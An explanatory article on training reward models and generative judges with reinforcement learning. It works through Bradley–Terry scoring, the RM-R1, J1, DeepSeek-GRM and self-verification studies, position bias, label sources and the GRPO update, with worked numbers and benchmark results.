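# Training reward models with reinforcement learning on small open language models

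## Reward models, and the reinforcement learning that trains them

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt or picks the best of several answers. Developers use its judgments to train another language model, called the policy, or to choose among that model's answers. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as proxies, which designers build so that a policy that earns a high reward also does what they intended. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness or good style, so developers have to use a learned approximation.

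While a policy is being trained, the reward model scores its answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Engineers can also use the reward model after training, without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-N selection, they sample several answers to the same prompt, say sixteen, and keep the one with the highest score.

Some tasks don't need a reward model. If a math problem has a known solution, a short program can compare the policy's final answer with it. A reward computed by a fixed rule like this is called a verifiable reward. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a language model for Indian languages, states the limit of this method: "Verifiable rewards only reach tasks with a checkable answer." To cover other tasks, the model's developers had two models write answers and a third label the better one, which produced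 about 98,000 labeled pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. They also trained a reward model and then trained the policy against it.

### One preference pair, two designs

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label for the better one. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes one with the prompt "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Answer A is a bare list of eleven items, among them anemia, jaundice, vision loss and "painful red or yellow skin lesions". Answer B, the correct choice, describes the disease as a genetic disorder of the red blood cells, gives seven symptoms with a sentence on each, and recommends seeing a healthcare provider.

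A scalar reward model scores each answer with a single number. It is a language model with a small added linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or a piece of one) into the score. The model takes the prompt with one answer at a time, so its scoring is pointwise. Scoring two answers takes two passes, which give the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$.

Training then needs a rule that connects scores with labels, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, derives the training loss from it. Each item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ allows the score $r$ to be any number, and for the sickle-cell pair gives

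$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeled answer:

$$L = -\log P(B \text{ beats } A)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The difference is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. Each training step changes the weights to widen the gap in B's favor. The push on that gap is proportional to one minus the probability, so it is more than twice as strong in the swapped case, where the model has the order wrong. Scores of 100.4 and 101.2 would also give 0.69 because only the difference matters, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

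A generative reward model, or judge, keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and writes its judgment as text. Chen and colleagues prompt the model to act as an impartial judge and to classify the task as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning task, the judge must first solve the problem itself. For chat, it must write a rubric with weights, justify the weights and compare the two answers against the rubric. In either case, it ends with the letter A or B between two fixed tags, and a program extracts that letter as the verdict.

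Their judge labelled the sickle-cell pair "chat" and gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%, citing the importance of correct information in medicine. It correctly chose B, judging B's symptoms more representative and treating skin lesions and vision loss, which A listed, as atypical of the disease. A second judge, trained with reinforcement learning but without first imitating a stronger model's reasoning, put its weight on relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity. It chose A for its wide range of symptoms and suggested that B's explanation of the disease might be unnecessary. This is only one pair, which the researchers picked to illustrate their method. It also shows a limit of the method. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and impair sight, so one of the two errors that the first judge found in A is doubtful, but a rule that checks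 only the final letter gives the same reward whether or not the judge's reasons are sound.

Some judges give a verdict without reasoning first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares "thinking" judges with "answer-only" judges, which output the verdict letter directly. Judges can also assess answers one at a time. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained pairwise judges, which see two answers side by side, and a pointwise judge, which reasons about a single answer and scores it from 0 to 10.

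Unlike pointwise scoring, pairwise judging is subject to position bias, which means the verdict may change when the two answers swap places. Whitehouse and colleagues measured this bias in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, before any training as a judge. On pairs where one answer was demonstrably correct, the model chose it 54.7% of the time in one order and 54.1% in the other. Its position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders, was only 30.2%. Independent coin flips would average 25%.

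### Two uses of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the outputs with higher rewards more likely. The phrase "reinforcement learning with reward models" can refer to two kinds of training, which are easy to confuse because both use the same algorithms.

The familiar kind of reinforcement learning trains a policy. Lambert describes the loop in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the optimizer updates the policy. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the reference, a frozen copy of the policy made before the training. The reward model stays fixed throughout.

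Reinforcement learning can also train the reward model itself. A judge that writes text is a language model, so it can be trained the same way, and Chen and colleagues treat their reward model "as if it is a policy model". The judge takes a preference pair and writes its reasoning and verdict. The reward is +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not. They optimize the judge with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several sampled outputs for the same prompt.

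| | Training a policy | Training a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model whose weights change | The policy | The judge |
| Input | A user's prompt | A prompt with two answers |
| Output | An answer | Reasoning and a verdict |
| Source of the reward | The reward model's judgment | A fixed rule that compares the verdict with the label |
| Frozen reference | The policy before this training | The judge before this training |

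The judge's letter can be checked against the letter in the dataset even on a question of taste with no certain answer, such as which of two stories is better. The reward is verifiable only in this narrow sense, and it is only as good as the labels.

Raychev and colleagues first trained judges of creative writing to match the labels of a larger reference model, using GRPO for the thinking judges. They then froze each judge and used its choices to train a policy that wrote two stories per prompt. This second step used online DPO (direct preference optimization), which raises the probability of the chosen story relative to the rejected one without computing a numerical reward. The judge's own training rewards only correct verdicts on a fixed set of pairs, so improving the judge's accuracy does not guarantee a better policy.

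Researchers used reinforcement learning to train policies several years before they used it to train reward models. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning could optimize a policy against a reward model built from human comparisons. Researchers applied the idea to the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and to summarization in 2020, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it the standard recipe for assistants in 2022. The reward models in that recipe were scalar. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues popularized an alternative, prompting an existing language model to act as a judge without special training. The next step was to fine-tune judges on better and worse examples of reasoning, as Mahan, Phung and colleagues did in *Generative Reward Models* (2024). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that had learned long reasoning through reinforcement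 learning with verifiable rewards. Within months several groups had applied the method to judges, in JudgeLRM, DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1. The language models underlying those judges are now old and their scores are out of date, but their controlled comparisons are still informative.

### What a model has been through before it becomes a judge

Almost everyone who trains a judge starts from a released model that has already gone through several stages of training, and the model may have learned something about judging at each stage.

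A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. It acquires most of its knowledge this way, but it tends to continue a prompt instead of replying to it. Instruction tuning teaches it to reply, mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given target texts. The loss is the negative log-probability of each target token, so training makes those tokens more likely. Many developers add a round of preference training, so an "instruct" model may already reflect the influence of a reward model. Some models then go through reasoning training, either by reinforcement learning on checkable problems or by distillation, which here means SFT on reasoning that a stronger model wrote. DeepSeek made its R1-distilled models by distillation, using 800,000 examples.

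SFT requires a text to copy, while reinforcement learning requires only a way to reward what the model writes, which explains the order of training in RM-R1. Chen and colleagues began with instruct versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. To give them reasoning to imitate, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge about 8,700 pairs and explain its judgments. Roughly a quarter of the explanations were incorrect, so they gave those to OpenAI's o3 with the right label and had it write corrected ones. After distillation on these explanations, they trained the judges with reinforcement learning on another 64,000 pairs. For judges that began from R1-distilled models, they skipped their own distillation and went straight to reinforcement learning.

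A "starting model" is the checkpoint from which a training run begins. For reinforcement learning in the Qwen branch of RM-R1, that is the distilled judge. Subtracting the original instruct model's accuracy from the final judge's accuracy therefore measures the combined effect of distillation and reinforcement learning. Papers often call any of these checkpoints a "base model", though the term can also mean a model that has only been pretrained.

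### Why researchers use small open models

A small open model here means one with public weights and up to about 14 billion parameters. The most obvious reason to use one as a judge is that policy training requires so many judgments. Raychev and colleagues use 192 prompts with two answers each at every step, and the judge compares each pair in both orders. This takes 384 judgments per step, or about 177,000 over the roughly 460 steps they chart. The pairwise judges of Whitehouse and colleagues settled at around 500 tokens of reasoning per judgment. At that length, the judge alone would generate roughly 88 million tokens in a single policy training run, though this estimate combines figures from two different studies.

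The time a reward model takes to compute rewards depends on its design as well as its size. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared an 8-billion-parameter generative judge with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that was frozen except for an added linear output layer. The larger judge took 10.7 times as long to compute the rewards, but the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of design. A small judge may also be good enough. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), policies trained with smaller scalar reward models matched one trained with an 8-billion-parameter model on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat. But Raychev and colleagues found substantial benefits from larger judges, so that result may not generalize.

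Smaller models also take fewer processors to train. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter judge on 8 Nvidia A100s, which a university group can obtain much more easily than the 64 used for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Xie and colleagues point out that a judge behind a company's interface depends on one snapshot of a model, which makes exact reproduction harder. Public weights let a researcher measure the same model before and after training, or build scalar and generative reward models from the same starting point. *RRC* (2026) does the latter, training both kinds from the same Llama models, at 3 and 8 billion parameters, on the same 40,500 labeled preferences. Even this comparison is not perfectly matched, because the generative models also learn from the human-written feedback that accompanies the labels.

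Raychev and colleagues released their code and results, which helps others repeat their experiments but does not ensure that they can. The team could not recover the exact configuration of every run, and they advise readers to treat the stated limits on prompt and answer length as nominal.

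## Turning labels and checkable answers into a reward

A judge is rewarded when its verdicts match the labels, so the reward can be no better than the labels, and what the judge learns depends largely on where they come from.

How much harm wrong labels do depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong at random, and a judge picks the truly better answer with probability $q$. If a match earns 1 and a mismatch earns 0, the judge's expected reward is

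$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q+\varepsilon\,(1-q)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,q$$

If one label in ten is wrong at random, a perfect judge gets an average reward of 0.9 and a coin flip gets 0.5. The average reward still rises with $q$, so random mistakes weaken the training signal but continue to favor the better judge. Systematic mistakes are more harmful. If annotators tend to prefer long answers even when a shorter one is better, a judge can get a higher reward by copying that preference. Its measured accuracy will then rise on any test whose labels have the same bias.

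### Where the labels come from

People can compare answers to any prompt, but someone has to condense their opinions into a label. HelpSteer2, a public dataset, contains human ratings of each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov et al., 2024) turned these ratings into preferences using the recommended weights of 0.65, 0.8, 0.45, 0.55 and −0.4, in that order. If two answers differ only in that one is rated one point higher on correctness and two points higher on verbosity, they tie, and a small change to either weight would determine which is preferred. Human labels are also expensive, and they become outdated as newer models surpass the ones whose answers were compared.

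Votes are a cheaper source of human preferences. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena see two models' answers to their own question and choose one. The benchmark PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) includes about 10,200 pairs with such votes. Another 12,700 pairs, called PPE Correctness, are labeled using a reference answer or a test of which answer is correct. Whitehouse and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, matched 68.0% of the votes and 76.5% of the correctness labels. Some of the disagreement with voters presumably comes from their differing tastes, though some must come from R1's own errors.

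A stronger model can label any number of pairs, but the judge then learns to predict that model's labels, including the mistakes. Raychev and colleagues trained their creative-writing judges on such labels, so the judges' accuracy measures agreement with a larger model. These labels may also need correcting before use. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) relabeled part of UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of AI-generated preferences, because of quality problems.

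Reference answers give the most dependable labels, but they cover the least of what makes an answer good. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it runs the code against tests. But faulty reasoning sometimes ends in the right number, and code that passes every test can fail on an untested input.

Liu and colleagues measured how much a reference answer improves a judge's accuracy. Their 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, chose correctly on 59.8% of the PPE Correctness pairs without the reference and on 91.6% with it in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 99.8% on graduate-level science questions, and from 50.1%, no better than chance, to 86.6% on programming problems. It rose only from 59.8% to 75.9% on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. During ordinary judge training, the reference stays out of the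 prompt and affects only the reward, so the judge has to reach its verdict without it.

Training a judge on math labels can improve its judgment on other subjects. Liu and colleagues retrained two judges without data from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 preference pairs in four categories. On Chat Hard, the category of difficult chat comparisons, the 16-billion-parameter judge's score fell from 74.3% to 63.4% and the 27-billion-parameter judge's from 78.3% to 70.4%. Both judges improved slightly on the easier Chat category.

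### The constructed pairs behind J1

J1, the Meta judge, learns from about 22,000 pairs and no human preference labels. Whitehouse and colleagues report 17,000 pairs built on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 5,000 built on MATH problems. They took the pairs from EvalPlanner, an earlier judge. The EvalPlanner paper, *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the exact counts as 17,588 and 4,141.

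To make the MATH pairs, a language model writes several solutions to a problem. A solution that reaches the known answer counts as better than one that doesn't.

WildChat prompts have no known answers, so Wang and colleagues had to create the worse answers themselves. They used the open model Mixtral 8x22B Instruct to sort the prompts by type and kept 20,582 that called for reasoning, expecting these to be hard. Mixtral's ordinary answer to each prompt served as the better one. They then gave Mixtral the prompt and that answer, and told it to write a modified prompt that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical" and to answer the modified prompt well, in a way that would not suit the original. This second answer served as the worse one.

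In an invented example, the original prompt might ask how to reverse a Python list while keeping the old list intact, and the altered prompt might ask how to reverse it in place. A clear, correct answer to the altered prompt would be a bad answer to the original. But the label is based on the expectation that this answer is worse, and nobody checks the individual pairs. If Mixtral's answer to the original prompt is wrong, or if the two prompts are too similar, the answer labeled "worse" may be just as good or better.

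A judge could learn several things from these pairs besides quality, most obviously relevance. The worse WildChat answer is a competent reply to a different question, so the judge can often pick the better answer by checking which one addresses the question asked. This skill is useful, but narrower than telling an excellent answer from a mediocre one on the same subject.

The judge could also pick up on how Mixtral produced the answers. Mixtral wrote the worse answer from a longer prompt that included the better answer, which may have caused consistent differences in length, openings or detail. Any such difference would help predict the label, and the judge would get the same reward for a correct choice whether it relied on that difference or weighed the content. But because Mixtral wrote both answers, the judge can't earn reward by recognizing a stronger model's style.

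In the MATH pairs, failed solutions may ramble or break off, which could let a judge spot them without checking the math. A judge might also solve the problem itself and compare final answers without reading the steps. This method is sound, but it doesn't teach the judge to assess the quality of an explanation.

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, the source of the pairs strongly affected the results. They used supervised learning to fine-tune Llama-3-70B-Instruct separately on pairs from different sources. Pairs from grade-school math problems raised its accuracy in RewardBench's Reasoning category from 78.5% to 83.0% and left Chat Hard almost unchanged at 58.8%. Pairs from WildChat reasoning prompts raised Chat Hard from 58.9% to 70.6%. Part of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, whose makers also produced many of the worse answers by answering a similar but different instruction, so a judge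 trained on altered instructions might have an advantage there. But that can't be the whole explanation, because pairs made the same way from WildChat coding prompts lowered Chat Hard to 55.9%. The coding pairs also raised the Safety category from 69.2% to 85.3%, so some of the benefit evidently comes from practice at judging and has little to do with the subject of the labels.

The evidence that constructed labels bring a judge closer to human opinion is less clear. Wang and colleagues repeated the training for five rounds on the WildChat reasoning prompts. RewardBench accuracy rose from 75.4% to 88.3%, but agreement with human judgments on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. GPT-4 agreed with those judgments 79.1% of the time, so there may have been little room to improve. Agreement with HelpSteer2's human labels rose more, from 65.5% to 71.0%. A judge trained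 on HelpSteer2 scored 85.6% on RewardBench. It was better at Reasoning than the judge trained on constructed pairs (86.7% against 81.0%) but much worse on Chat Hard (70.0% against 84.2%).

For J1 itself, the evidence is indirect. Its 8-billion-parameter version improved from 54.0% to 73.4% on RM-Bench, which combines subtle errors with misleading differences in style, so it can't have learned only superficial cues.

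### J1's rewards and output formats

Call the labeled better answer $y^+$ and the worse one $y^-$, and let $v(x,a,b)$ be the answer that the judge picks for prompt $x$ when $a$ comes first and $b$ second. J1's basic reward is for a correct verdict:

$$R_{\text{correct}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v(x,a,b)=y^+\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A stricter reward requires the correct verdict in both orders:

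$$R_{\text{both}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v(x,y^+,y^-)=y^+ \text{ and } v(x,y^-,y^+)=y^+\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second reward targets position bias. If the training data contain every pair in both orders, a judge that always picks the first answer averages 0.5 under the basic reward, the same as one that guesses at random. Under the second reward, always picking the first answer scores 0, while guessing at random averages 0.25. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch to compute this reward.

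They trained judges in four output formats. In each, the judge reasons first, and any scores run from 0 to 10.

| Format | The judge reads | The judge outputs | It earns 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Both answers | A or B | The letter matches the label |
| Two scores | Both answers | A score for each | The better answer has the higher score |
| Scores with verdict | Both answers | Two scores, then A or B | The letter matches the label, whatever the scores |
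| Single score | One answer | One score | The better answer scores higher across two separate judgments |

The single-score format is the pointwise judge, and its training needs no numerical labels. Whitehouse and colleagues split each preference pair into two tasks. The judge scores $y^+$ in one and $y^-$ in the other, without seeing the rival answer, and a rule then compares the two scores:

$$R_{\text{point}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(x,y^+)>s(x,y^-)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

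Scores of 3 and 2 receive the same reward as scores of 9 and 1, so the judge learns from the labels how to order answers but not what a "7" means. Because the two scores share a reward, a sensible score for one answer can go unrewarded if the judge misjudges the other.

Whitehouse and colleagues compared the remedies for position bias on PPE Correctness and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs. In the table, "inconsistent" means that a pairwise judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places, or that a pointwise judge gave both answers the same score. "Untrained" is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any training as a judge. All the judges have 8 billion parameters, and the figures are percentages.

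| Judge | PPE Correctness: right in both orders | PPE Correctness: inconsistent | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, pairwise | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| J1, each pair in one random order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| J1, each pair in both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| J1, both-orders reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
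| Untrained, pointwise | 42.9 | 25.1 | 46.3 | 26.9 |
| J1, pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |

Showing the judge both orders made little difference on the large benchmark. The both-orders reward helped more by making the judge more consistent, but single-order accuracy on PPE Correctness fell from 59.2% to 58.4%. Some order bias also remained. On JudgeBench, the judge trained with this reward was right 52.3% of the time in one order and 64.6% in the other.

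The pointwise judge has the best figures in the table, but most of its lead over the pairwise judges existed before training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted to score one answer at a time, already outperformed the pairwise judge trained on both orders. The measure also favors the pointwise format, because a pairwise judge must choose correctly in both orders. With ties broken at random, the pointwise judge would choose correctly on about 58.5% of the PPE Correctness pairs, almost the same as the pairwise judge in a single order. Pointwise scoring therefore removes the effect of order but does little else to help identify the better answer.

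Averaging several scores for each answer makes ties rarer. Averaging 32 scores raised the pointwise judge from 53.8% to 60.7%, while a majority vote over 32 verdicts raised the pairwise judge from 59.2% to 61.9%. The pointwise judge generates 300 to 400 tokens per judgment, compared with about 500 for the pairwise judge, but it needs two judgments for each pair.

The three pairwise formats differed little. Accuracy on PPE Correctness was 59.2% with a verdict, 59.7% with two scores and 59.3% with both. The format with both did worst on FollowBenchEval, a test of instructions with several requirements, at 41.0% against 48.3% for the verdict alone. That test has only 205 pairs, so the gap is 15 pairs.

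The team also varied the reward. Subtracting a point for a wrong verdict changed PPE Correctness from 59.2% to 59.1%, raised JudgeBench from 42.0% to 44.9% and lowered FollowBenchEval from 48.3% to 42.0%. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of outputs, so scoring a wrong verdict −1 instead of 0 should barely alter the training. These changes are probably chance variation between runs, and the same may be true of other gaps of a few points on the small benchmarks. A bonus for correct formatting brought PPE Correctness to 58.3% and JudgeBench to 40.3%. A prompt that told the judge to plan its evaluation first gave 58.9% and 44.3% on the same two benchmarks.

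In a later version of their paper, Whitehouse and colleagues trained one 32-billion-parameter judge on both the two-score and single-score formats. As a pairwise judge, it chose correctly in both orders of the responses on 67.0% of the PPE Correctness pairs, compared with 65.2% for a judge trained only on pairs. As a pointwise judge, it reached 70.6%, compared with 69.3% for one trained only on the pointwise format.

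### Principles, critiques and scores in DeepSeek-GRM

J1 prompts the judge to include evaluation criteria in its reasoning. Self-Principled Critique Tuning, the method behind DeepSeek-GRM, makes writing them a separate step. The judge reads a prompt with one or more answers, writes principles, critiques each answer against them and gives each answer a whole-number score, normally from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues call this pointwise because every answer gets its own score. But the judge sees all the answers together, so the format is closer to J1's two-score format than to its single-score format, and the order of the answers can still affect the result.

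A preliminary test gave Liu and colleagues a reason to train a judge to write better principles. GPT-4o scored 76.1% on Chat Hard without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, it reached 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B went from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filter used the labels of the test questions, so some of the added accuracy may come from information about the right answers.

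The first of two training stages was supervised fine-tuning, which taught the format. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged each training item three times. The researchers discarded judgments whose scores contradicted the label, and dropped items the model got right all three times because they were too easy. For hard items, they also put the best answer in the prompt and asked for a judgment that matched it. When given the answer, however, the model sometimes skipped the analysis a critique requires, especially on reasoning tasks. The process yielded 186,000 judgments, which the researchers mixed with 1.07 million general instruction examples.

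The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 237,000 items. Let $S_i$ be the judge's score for answer $i$ out of $n$, and let $j$ be the answer with the best label. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n\ge 2 \text{ and } S_j>S_i \text{ for every } i\ne j\\ 1 & \text{if } n=1 \text{ and } S_1 \text{ equals the label}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the judge ranks several answers, the reward depends only on which one it puts first, and a tie for first earns −1. The judge is given a single answer only when the question has a checkable solution, and the label is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

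In one of the published examples, a student asks for a review of behavioral neuroscience explained through analogies or metaphors. Both answers compare the brain to a city and cover similar ground. The judge gave 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage, 20% to clarity and 20% to engagement. In its critique, the judge credited the first answer with thorough coverage and the second with more creative analogies, and it scored them 8 and 9. The label marks the second answer as better, so these scores would earn +1 under the training rule. Scores of 1 and 10 would also earn +1, while 8 and 8 would earn −1. The principles and critiques affect the reward only through the scores.

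Writing principles seems to help. The 27-billion-parameter judge averaged 69.9% across the researchers' benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that wrote no principles. Reinforcement learning added 1.1 points after training on the supervised judgments (from 68.8% to 69.9%) and 2.6 points without that training (from 66.1% to 68.7%), which suggests that the benefits of the two stages partly overlap.

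### Judging one solution as right or wrong

With a reference answer, a judge can also learn to give an absolute verdict on a single solution. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to judge their own solutions this way. This is a different team from the one behind RM-R1.

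At each step, the model attempts each math problem in a batch eight times, and a program marks every attempt by comparing its final answer with the reference. The researchers discard malformed or overlong attempts and any problem that the model never solves. They then choose equal numbers of right and wrong attempts from many problems. The model receives a problem with one of these attempts, reasons about the attempt and declares it correct or incorrect. It earns a reward when this verdict agrees with the program's mark, but no reward for solving problems.

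The even split between correct and incorrect attempts keeps a model from earning most of the reward by rejecting everything. If nine attempts in ten were wrong, as might happen early in training on hard problems, that strategy would earn 90% of the available reward, compared with half on balanced data. Generating fresh attempts at every step also keeps the examples close to the model's current ability.

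Chen, Wang and colleagues compared training a model to verify solutions with ordinary training, in which the model is rewarded for solving the problems. They first tested how well the models judged solutions written by a different model, an R1-distilled Qwen. The 1.5-billion-parameter model judged 45.6% of them correctly before training, 46.0% after learning to solve and 62.3% after learning to verify. The 3-billion model's figures were 59.8%, 55.2% and 65.7%, and the 7-billion model's were 64.5%, 68.8% and 69.5%. At 7 billion parameters, learning to verify therefore helped barely more than learning to solve.

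The more surprising result is about the models' own problem solving. The table shows their average accuracy on six math benchmarks and their average solution length.

| Starting model | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to verify | Tokens after training to solve | Tokens after training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
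| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to verify solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, with much shorter solutions. This comparison leaves out the starting models, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training improved them. A separate test of the 1.5-billion-parameter model includes them. With a majority vote over sampled answers, the starting model solved 52.2% of the problems in MATH500, a subset of MATH. Training to solve raised this to 54.2%, and training to verify raised it to 55.2%. On a set of olympiad problems, the figures were 22.4%, 23.4% and 25.8%. In this test, training to verify improved problem solving by about three points, and training to solve improved it by only one or two.

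Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to the model checking its work at better times. To test this, they took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes and asked the 7-billion-parameter model to continue. After verification training, the model recovered from the mistakes considerably more often than the starting model did, while training to solve problems improved recovery only marginally. This supports their explanation but doesn't establish that better checking shortened the solutions.

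They also alternated the two kinds of training, building the verification examples from the model's most recent attempts at solving problems. Average accuracy reached 22.7% for the smallest model and 40.3% for the largest, higher than with either kind of training alone. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 29.4%, no better than with verification training alone.

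## How the GRPO update changes a judge

After a rule gives each judgment a reward, the training algorithm uses the rewards to change the judge's weights. In Lambert's summary, the methods in this family multiply the direction of weight change that makes an output more likely by a number for how good the output was. The update makes the output more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Researchers call this number the advantage because it measures how much better the output did than expected.

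PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard, estimates the expected reward with an extra language model trained alongside the policy. GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, instead uses the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt. This saves the memory the extra model would occupy, which matters when training on a few processors.

### One training step

Take one preference pair in one order. The judge writes a group of $G$ judgments, sampling at random so that the reasoning and sometimes the verdict differ. A program reads the verdicts and gives judgment $i$ the reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

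$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose six of eight judgments are correct and the rewards are 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one, as in J1. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct judgment gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or +0.58, and each wrong one gets −0.75/0.433, or −1.73. With RM-R1's rewards of 1 and −1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866. The advantages are 0.5/0.866 and −1.5/0.866, which are again +0.58 and −1.73.

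The same holds for any rewards $r'_i=a\,r_i+b$ with $a>0$. Subtracting the mean removes $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $a$. A bonus given to every judgment in the group therefore has no effect. Chen and colleagues tried adding a reward for correct formatting and found no significant difference. They attribute this to the distilled judges already formatting their output properly.

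If a share $p$ of the group is correct, the advantages are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct judgment and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one.

| Correct judgments out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none wrong |

GRPO gives more weight to each judgment with the rarer result. This helps when the judge gets a hard pair right only once, but it also increases the effect of wrong labels. If a label is wrong and the judge picks the better answer seven times out of eight, the one judgment that agrees with the label gets an advantage of +2.65.

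GRPO then changes the judge's weights $\theta$ to increase the following objective, which Chen and colleagues give in slightly different notation:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\lvert j_i\rvert}\sum_{t=1}^{\lvert j_i\rvert}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big)\right]$$

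$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(j_{i,t}\mid x,j_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(j_{i,t}\mid x,j_{i,<t})}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbb{E}$ | The average over training pairs and sampled judgments |
| $x$ | The judge's input, containing the prompt and both answers |
| $j_i$, $\lvert j_i\rvert$ | Judgment $i$ and its length in tokens |
| $j_{i,t}$, $j_{i,<t}$ | Token $t$ of that judgment, and the tokens before it |
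| $\pi_\theta$ | The judge with its current weights |
| $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | The judge as it was when it wrote the judgments |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | The frozen reference |
| $\rho_{i,t}$ | How far the token's probability has changed since the judge wrote it |
| $\epsilon$ | The clipping range, which is 0.2 in RM-R1 |
| $\beta$ | The weight of the KL penalty |

Clipping matters because the algorithm uses the same judgments for several updates. Chen and colleagues split a batch of 1,024 into mini-batches of 128, which makes eight updates per batch. Every ratio $\rho$ is 1 at the first update, so clipping can only affect the later ones. If a token in a correct judgment started with a probability of 0.50, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the probability reaches 0.60. For a token that started at 0.01, the limit is 0.012. In a wrong judgment, the objective stops rewarding further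 decreases once the token's probability has fallen by a fifth.

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the judge's token probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is zero when the two are identical, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes the difference.

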